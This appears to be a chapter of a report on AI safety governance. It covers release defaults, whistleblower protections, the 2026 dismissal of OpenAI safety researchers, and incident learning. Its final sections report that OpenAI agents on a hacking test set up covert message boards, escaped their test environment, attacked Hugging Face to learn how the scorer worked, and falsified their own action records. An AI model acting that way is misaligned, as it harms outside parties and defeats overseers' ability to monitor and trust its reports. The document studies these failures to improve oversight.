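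One argument for the opposite default is that nobody can prove a model safe. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests could do so, because people can put a general-purpose model to an unlimited number of uses. If "show that it is safe" means certainty, the company can never release anything. Delay also has drawbacks. Doctors and programmers go without a better tool, and the company loses revenue that could pay for safety research and may lose customers to a careless rival. Sometimes the new model is safer than the one people are using, so waiting prolongs a known risk. Some faults also appear only in use. The public noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, after OpenAI's tests had missed it.

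A simple calculation shows when each default makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw, *d* the chance that another month of tests would find it, *H* the harm it would cause, and *C* the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the delay costs $200 million and the tests would find half of such flaws, waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than $400 million.

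| Harm if the flaw reaches the public | Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 40% |
| $100 billion | 0.4% |

Critics can fairly be asked for substantial evidence that something is wrong when the smaller harm is at stake. For the larger harm, a chance of 1 in 250 is enough to justify waiting. No tester could be expected to demonstrate a danger that unlikely, so the people who want to launch should have to show that the chance is lower still. Nobody knows *p* this precisely, and a company will be tempted to choose a convenient value and will tend to count only its own losses. If it would bear a tenth of the $100 billion, its private threshold rises from 0.4% to 4%, which is ten times too high for everyone else. This is a strong reason to agree on the default before a launch and to give people outside the company a say in it.

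A company can usually choose something between a full release and none. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank to use a model it urgently needs before anyone has finished checking it, but the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or watch it more closely. An AI developer can similarly start with a few thousand users, or withhold the tools that let a model act on other computers. A limited release works well for faults like flattery, which show up early and which the company can reverse, but much less well for theft of the model's weights, because the company cannot get them back.

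### Anti-patterns in questioning a release

Most of these habits save time or avoid an argument, which is why sensible people adopt them. *Groupthink*, a term popularised by the psychologist Irving Janis in 1972, is the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement so much that its members stop examining alternatives. Later experiments supported only parts of his theory, but self-censorship in meetings is common enough for a company to guard against it.

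| Anti-pattern | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A launch date fixed before the tests finish | Marketing has booked the event, and testers learn how many days they have by counting back from it | Set the length of testing first, and announce a date only after the results are in |
| Numbers that override expert unease | The launch document has a page of scores, and the testers' comments are in an appendix or missing | Let a small number of experienced testers trigger a short delay, during which they look for examples and build a test |
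| Review too late to change anything | Reviewers see the model in its final week, and every remedy they can suggest is a filter or a warning label | Hold reviews before training and midway through it, when the company can still change the data or the rewards |
| Groupthink | The vote is always unanimous, the most senior person speaks first, and doubts come out in the corridor afterwards | Collect written verdicts before the meeting, and have the leader speak last |
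| Red-team findings that nobody must answer | The same finding appears in reports on two successive models, and no one can name its owner | Require a signed answer to every serious finding before release, and have the auditors check a sample |

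## Making it safe for staff to raise concerns

A launch review gathers opinions from the people a company chooses to ask. Often someone else notices a problem first, such as an engineer who finds that monitoring was off during a test, or a contractor who keeps seeing the same odd output. The company finds out only if that person speaks up, which usually carries more personal risk than keeping quiet.

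### Why people stay silent

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 34 said they had at some point felt unable to raise a problem with a boss. Their most common fear was being seen as complainers or troublemakers. Many also thought speaking up would achieve nothing. Protecting staff from punishment reduces the fear, but they will go on thinking it is pointless to speak up until they see a report lead to change.

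Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that speaking up will not bring punishment or ridicule. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, came to the idea through a study of eight hospital units, published in 1996. The better-led units had higher rates of detected drug errors, the opposite of what she had expected, and the rates differed about tenfold between units. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. Edmondson concluded that the more open units were probably catching and reporting more of their mistakes, not making more. The sample was small, and nobody could count the errors that staff had hidden.

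Her larger study, published in 1999, covered 51 teams at one manufacturing company. She surveyed 427 members, asking, for example, whether their team held mistakes against people, and had managers and others outside the teams rate the teams' performance. Members of psychologically safer teams more often asked for help and discussed errors, and the teams that did these things got better ratings. This is a correlation, so success may also have made some teams feel safe.

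Edmondson measured relations within a team, but a safety researcher may be more afraid of people several levels above the team. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often could not get a concern resolved, because they could not risk their jobs or because the organisation's incentives favoured going ahead. Widder and colleagues concluded that training people to spot ethical problems is not enough if they have no power to act on them.

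More recent evidence from AI companies is mixed. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading developers signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). So some AI staff are willing to speak up, but signing a general statement alongside a thousand colleagues is much less risky than reporting a specific fault in a manager's project.

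### What one punishment can do

If five people know about a problem and each independently speaks up with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them speaks up is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

| Chance that each person speaks | Chance that anyone speaks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

The formula assumes that each person's silence is independent of the others'. A visible punishment breaks that assumption because all five people see it, so a company may not be able to rely on its staff to speak up when most of them are nervous.

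Suppose that five people know about a problem and each decides independently whether to report it. Half the time they trust the company, and each speaks with probability 0.5. The other half of the time a recent dismissal has frightened them, and each speaks with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one speaks is 97% in the first case and 41% in the second, or 69% overall. Using the average probability of 0.3 would give 83%, so the company misses the problem almost twice as often as the average suggests. Telling more people about the problem helps less than one might expect. If a dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking to 0.02, there is only a one in three chance that any of twenty people who know will report it.

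These figures are invented. The effect does not depend on whether the punishment was deserved, because colleagues react to what they believe happened. A company that dismisses someone for a good reason but cannot explain it may frighten staff as much as one that retaliates.

### A working system, step by step

If an evaluator discovers two weeks before launch that a third of the test runs on a new model were not monitored, she should have five routes for raising the concern, and she should be free to skip any of them.

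1. *Her line manager.* This is the quickest route and will settle most problems. It fails if the manager caused the problem or has a bonus that depends on the launch.
2. *An independent channel.* A compliance officer or ombudsman outside research and product takes the report and can demand the logs.
3. *An anonymous route.* An outside firm runs a mailbox that lets investigators ask her questions without learning her name. This gives limited protection if only three people could have known about the missing monitoring, so the investigator should first look for another way to "discover" it, such as a routine audit of all test runs.
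4. *A board contact.* A named director who is not an executive receives reports about senior managers, and any report that has passed its deadline.
5. *An outside regulator.* The company tells staff which authorities they may approach, and that they do not need permission.

Whichever route she chooses, someone acknowledges her report within a day or two and tells her when she will get an answer, which must be before the launch. The person responsible must then give her the same kind of written answer that a red team gets for its findings. If she thinks the answer is wrong, she can take her concern to the board contact.

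The company's duty to an employee who raises a concern continues after it has answered her. Three, six and twelve months later, somebody outside her reporting line checks whether her pay, performance rating and projects have fallen behind those of similar colleagues. If a manager wants to dismiss her during that year, a person with no stake in the original complaint examines the evidence first. This review delays the dismissal by only a few days, and a manager with good evidence should pass it easily, which should reassure managers who may worry that a poor employee could become unsackable by filing a report.

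Channels like these will also attract mistaken and petty complaints. The best evidence that they are still worthwhile comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analysed more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand American companies. When staff used a firm's reporting system more, the firm later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Good management may explain both the higher use and the fewer lawsuits, but the result fits Edmondson's findings in hospitals, where more reports also went with better management.

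### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

A channel for raising concerns is of little use to someone who has signed away the right to speak. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, had a stake worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former staff that it would not enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the threat to their equity and was embarrassed by it.

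The secrecy clause did more damage than an ordinary gagging term because outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff could reasonably have concluded that there was little to complain about. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses. It acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained them, and it released the people who had signed.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked AI companies for four things:

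- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned pay for making it;
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last is the hardest for a company to accept, since the employee decides when the other routes have failed. But without some version of it, a company could ignore every internal report and still punish anyone who went further.

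### What the companies now promise

OpenAI published its full policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy gives staff several ways to report concerns internally, including an anonymous hotline. It also affirms their right to go to government agencies and forbids retaliation. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The institute added that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements.

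In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. The second promise addresses the secrecy that made OpenAI's agreements so effective. The first is weaker because the officer has many other roles under the policy.

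Google's general code of conduct, which prohibits retaliation and provides a helpline, covers Google DeepMind's staff, but the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework set up no separate route for raising concerns about AI risks. In its own framework, published the same year, xAI promised protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This might not cover employees worried about a danger they expect to arise two model generations later.

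These texts mostly cover who may speak and through which channel. They cover in much less detail how quickly the company must answer and who checks for retaliation, although staff can observe these most easily.

### The law in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

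| | SB 53 | EU directive | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff | AI employees |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law |
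| Whom they may tell | Managers, colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem, the state attorney general and federal authorities | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | The company or the authorities |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. They do not mention that SB 53 also protects reports of breaches of the act itself, including a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Still, an employee who expects a model to break into another company's computers might struggle to show a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 also covers only a narrow list of people, so a product engineer who discovers a danger may have no protection under it and would have to rely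 on California's older law, which protects reports of illegal acts.

SB 53 is stronger on procedure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and present reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps employees because they can rarely prove a manager's motive.

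The EU directive also shifts the burden of proof to the employer. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. That is fast enough for most workplaces but too slow for a concern about a launch two weeks away. The directive covers only breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious failure to do that can be a breach. It is less clear how much the national laws implementing the directive would protect an employee in San Francisco.

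In the United States, protection for private employees mostly depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the only state whose law generally protects reports of more than legal violations. Grassley's bill would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a danger, even if no law forbids the conduct, and would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals had become law by late August.

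### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

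METR was at the centre of the dispute because Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and OpenAI had asked it to investigate the attack independently. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

A week after the first reports, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny acting outside their jobs. They and OpenAI have given different reasons for the dismissals.

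- *Korbak* said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time".
- *Balesni* said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models *monitorable*, so that people can still check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The letter says that directors and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
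- *Wang* said the reason given was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that involved more than one breach of clear policies and went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and said that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company also agreed with the recommendations in their letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken.

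Reports later in October gave some support to each side. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how this came up in a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. Many security-conscious people routinely use disappearing messages, so the setting does not show that anyone leaked anything. But it prevents the company from checking what its staff sent, and the staff from proving that they sent nothing improper.

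Outsiders do not know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, which written rule covered it, or whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's belief that the researchers lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three had posted in September in favour of slowing down or about safety risks, which makes retaliation possible. But by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, so public support for a slowdown cannot by itself explain why OpenAI dismissed these three.

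The researchers are not neutral witnesses, and their evidence for a chilling effect is what they heard from former colleagues. The effect is still plausible, because staff can't tell from OpenAI's statements what is allowed, whether or not they believe the company. OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing how many internal reports staff made, and how many questions they asked outside evaluators, before and after October.

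One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or restrict its access, has not come true so far. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside assessors working inside the company. The assessors may publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information.

### Confidentiality against safety disclosure

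Casar's letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", which does not quite fit their own account. A whistleblower reveals something an employer wants to keep hidden, whereas Korbak and Balesni say they were sharing information with OpenAI's knowledge, as part of their jobs. The distinction also has legal consequences, because METR and Redwood are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. An employee who took the same information to California's attorney general might have had more protection than one who took it to the evaluator the company had hired.

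An AI developer has good reasons to keep some things secret. Model weights, working attack methods and customers' data can all do harm if they leak. Sometimes the same fact is both a trade secret and a safety warning, and leaking it can make the danger worse even when the leaker means well. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique behind Astra that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The public has an interest in knowing that, but Korbak and colleagues, who deny being the source, say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree limits on such techniques.

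Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The claim is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face case, since METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, and METR's contacts at the company could lose their jobs over how they helped.

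A company can reduce the conflict by making most decisions before an investigation starts.

1. *List what must never leave the company*, such as weights and passwords, and let approved evaluators see everything else that is relevant.
2. *Name one person who rules on doubtful cases within a day.* If that person does not answer in time, the employee may go ahead with anything not on the list.
3. *Keep the conversation on a channel that stores a record.* This protects the employee as well as the company.
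4. *Give written reasons for any punishment.* OpenAI may have had a duty of privacy towards the three researchers, but that would not have stopped it from telling the researchers themselves which rule they had broken.
5. *Let someone independent check the evidence.* A retired judge or an outside lawyer could read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion.

The second step carries some risk, because an employee might release something harmful while the responsible person is ill or asleep. But an evaluator who has to wait a week for each document can hardly investigate during an incident like the one in July.

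If Wang's account is complete, she made an honest mistake and reported it at once, and a just culture should protect her. But if OpenAI found that she had opened the inbox repeatedly and read it for her own purposes, dismissal may have been fair. Staff who hear only her account will learn that it is safer not to report a mistake.

### Other disputed cases

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety planning document with outside researchers for feedback, after removing sensitive details. In the account Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner had earlier received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and the company questioned him about the team's "loyalty" before dismissing him. He also said OpenAI told him the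 memo was why it dismissed him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees learn from this.

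It is equally hard for a company to prove that a single dismissal was not retaliation, because employees who raise concerns can also break rules. The board's auditors could learn more by looking at all the cases together. Suppose 100 employees raise serious concerns in a year, and the company normally dismisses 3% of staff in similar jobs. About three of the 100 would be expected to lose their jobs anyway. If twelve do, the company needs to explain the higher rate, even if each manager's file looks convincing.

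Some employees resign before raising their concerns publicly. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public letter that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The letter helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same legislation. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes the researcher's warning as a concern that AI could escape human control. The term "whistleblower" fits only loosely, because the warning is a judgement about the technology rather than an exposure of a hidden breach. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) links to a video whose title mentions testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", but the title names nobody and does not establish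 that Coxon testified or what any witness said.

### Concerns that nobody answers

Casar's letter also describes a concern that staff raised with executives to no effect. Citing the New York Times, it says that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Constantin adds that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

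On the day of the second letter, OpenAI reported that its new monitoring system raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the attack. The system might have done less well in July, because a known attack is easier to detect. But the result suggests that the two employees had identified an important gap. They had been able to raise their concern, and nothing in the lawmakers' account suggests that OpenAI punished them for it. But no rule obliged anyone to act on their warning, as was also the case for the testers of GPT-4o.

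Letters from members of Congress create publicity, but they are a poor substitute for such a rule because companies have no legal duty to answer them. In 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about insiders' warnings. Casar's group later asked eleven sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November 2026.

Companies can also respond to concerns by reorganising. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at technology companies in which idealistic employees speak out, and the company then breaks up their team and declares the team's work to be everyone's responsibility. An employee who expects this has to consider her colleagues' jobs as well as her own.

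### Anti-patterns in raising concerns

| Anti-pattern | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A channel nobody uses | A company with thousands of staff gets no reports in a year, and people stopped in the corridor cannot say how to make one | Tell all staff each quarter how many reports came in and what changed, and ask a sample of them what would put them off |
| Loyalty tests | Investigators ask what an employee thinks of the leadership or whom she is friends with, and managers describe critics as poor team players | Restrict investigations to possible breaches of a written rule, and have someone outside the reporting line approve each one |
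| Gagging terms | Leavers have a few days to sign, stand to lose pay they have already earned, and may not mention the agreement | Exempt safety concerns from every contract, and release former staff in writing |
| Concerns heard but never answered | The employee gets thanks but no decision, and raises the same problem before the next launch | Give each report an owner and a date, and send it to the board contact automatically if the date passes |

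The first remedy will backfire if executives treat a rise in reports as bad news. A manager who has to reduce the number can do so most easily by discouraging people from reporting, and the teams where staff are most afraid will then appear to be doing best.

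## Reporting and learning from incidents and near misses

A company that receives a report can just fix the fault, or it can also find out why its defences missed it and who else has the same problem. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

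### From a report to a repair

Learning from an incident takes six steps, and a company can stall at any of them.

1. *Define what people must report.* The list should name events, including near misses: a model reaches a system outside its test environment, a test runs without monitoring, or a filter lets through a request it should have blocked. Without a list, an engineer who sees something odd has to decide alone whether it counts.
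2. *Make reporting easy.* The first form should take five minutes, and investigators can ask for details later.
3. *Investigate beyond the last person involved.* If one mistyped setting exposed a network, the investigator asks why a typing error was enough.
4. *Change something.* Each change has an owner and a date. Removing a hazard works better than reminding people to be careful.
5. *Check that the change worked.* Someone tries to cause the same harm by a different route.
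6. *Tell others.* Other teams need the lesson first, then other developers and anyone the failure may have affected.

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in health care, argued in 2016 that hospitals that copied aviation's reporting systems had often collected huge numbers of reports but investigated too few of them.

### Aviation's confidential reports

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and its rules give people a reason to use it:

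- A pilot who reports a breach within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the breach in another way. The breach must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years.
- The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports to the authorities.
- For everything else, NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details, and the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone.
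- NASA sends out warnings about urgent hazards, publishes a monthly bulletin and keeps a public database.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, for a total of more than two million. Because reporting is voluntary, these figures do not measure how often incidents happen. A rise in reports about one runway may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report problems there.

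Denmark provides some evidence that protecting people who report mistakes leads to more reports. A 2001 law guaranteed confidentiality and immunity to aviation staff who reported their mistakes, and reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to immunity. It is harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and cockpit warnings have also improved.

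Several features of aviation's reporting system do not carry over to AI. Engineers at an AI developer fear losing their jobs rather than a licence, and an outside body like NASA cannot stop an employer from dismissing them. Removing names from reports also protects them less, because there are only a few frontier developers and a description of the model may identify the team. A report about a confusing airport chart is safe to publish, but one that describes a working method for escaping a test environment may not be. Odd behaviour in a model is also harder to recognise as a warning than a missed altitude.

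AI developers do have one advantage, because they can keep a transcript of almost everything a model does in a test and search it for incidents that nobody reported.

### Sorting errors from recklessness

In a just culture, someone has to decide which mistakes were honest and which conduct was reckless. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought the idea into American health care, used three categories: human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. Suppose three engineers at an AI company each let a model under test reach the open internet for a night, and no harm follows.

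| Engineer | What happened | Category | What the company does about the person | What it does about the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | She copied the team's standard network settings. A colleague had changed them the week before, and they no longer blocked outside traffic | Honest error | Thanks her for reporting it | Tests the standard settings automatically after every change |
| Ben | The approved connection was slow, so he opened a direct one to finish by Friday, as most of his team do. He forgot to close it | Risky shortcut | Explains the danger to him and to his manager | Speeds up the approved connection and makes direct ones expire after an hour |
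| Carla | An alert told her that the model was probing an outside server. She muted it because the model's score was rising, and told nobody | Recklessness | Disciplines her, perhaps by dismissal | Stops any one person from muting such an alert |

The outcome was the same in each case, so it cannot be used to sort them. James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing. Most of Ben's colleagues would have, so punishing him would only teach them to hide the practice. Ben should not be blamed under this test, but that does not show the practice is safe, because a whole team can come to regard a dangerous habit as normal.

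Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, distrusts this kind of sorting. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argued that who draws the line matters more than where a company draws it. If the model had broken into a hospital through Ben's connection, many people would call Ben reckless, although his own actions would have been the same. Ben's manager would have a particular reason to agree, because blaming Ben would draw attention away from the Friday deadline the manager had set. Dekker later recommended asking first who has been hurt, what they need, and whose duty it is to provide it. A company will still have to deal with someone like Carla, but it can give the decision to a person outside her reporting line and, where possible, not tell that person how the incident turned out until they have decided.

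Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a critic of Perrow's theory of accidents, wants investigators to spend less time on individuals. She treats an accident as a failure of control. In her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory, investigators work upwards from the equipment through operators and managers to regulators. At each level they ask what that level should have prevented, and what information and pressures made people's actions seem reasonable to them. Even in Carla's case, they would ask why the company designed an alert that the person with the most interest in the score could switch off.

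Critics reply that if the system is always at fault, nobody is accountable. An executive who cut the monitoring budget can blame "the system" too, and people who suffered harm receive an explanation that doesn't identify anyone responsible. Dekker answers that people are accountable when they explain fully what they did and help to repair the damage, which frightened staff will not do. This is persuasive for engineers, who mostly work within arrangements that others made, but less so for executives, who make them. A company can meet the objection by applying Marx's categories at every level. An executive who reads a written warning that tests are running unmonitored, and leaves them that way to protect the schedule, has more in common with Carla than with Asha.

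### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym set up an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

OpenAI traces the events to the spring in its August 2026 technical report. The agents exchanged messages through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice.

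| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a stepping stone to other systems | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
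| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it, withdrew a shared password and blocked the known flaws. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems led responders to stolen Hugging Face passwords | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. OpenAI went public on 21 July |

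The decision of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. The mistake was understandable, because a model taking a hacking test is supposed to hack, and a network scan may have looked like normal test behaviour. But the responders had also found the message board, which was not part of any test. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see why it mattered. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid it from them, so this looks like structural secrecy.

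The July repair was too narrow. It closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly, and they kept looking for another route. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, then made a new message board by writing their notes into folder names. These agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use, so the company may have been teaching its models to communicate through message boards for weeks.

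All three conditions that OpenAI says combined to cause the attack had been present two months earlier, according to its own chronology: impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. On 8 May, an agent that could not open the files it needed spent a long time on the problem and tried to break into Artifactory. By 13 May, agents were leaving one another notes asking for missing files. The attack was new in its scale, but these earlier events make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of its cause as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

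OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the company's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test. OpenAI found out only because agents later attacked its own systems, and it needed information from Hugging Face to confirm the connection.

### Two investigations with different limits

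In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe METR's investigation at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, partly because they pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back to see more. They drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Investigators of AI incidents therefore have to check whether the agent has altered its records, a problem that air accident investigators do not normally face with flight recorders. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

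The agreed scope of the investigation excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, its planned repairs and the earlier episodes in training. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew in May and June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text, although METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgements in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

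A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents whether or not the airline agrees. METR itself has since called for more extensive investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower inquiry first.

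### What OpenAI changed, and what California alleges

OpenAI later made much more extensive repairs than those of 5 July. It removed Artifactory from the research environment, and now requires risky code from its models to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent network barriers. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, having previously done this mainly when staff used the models for coding.

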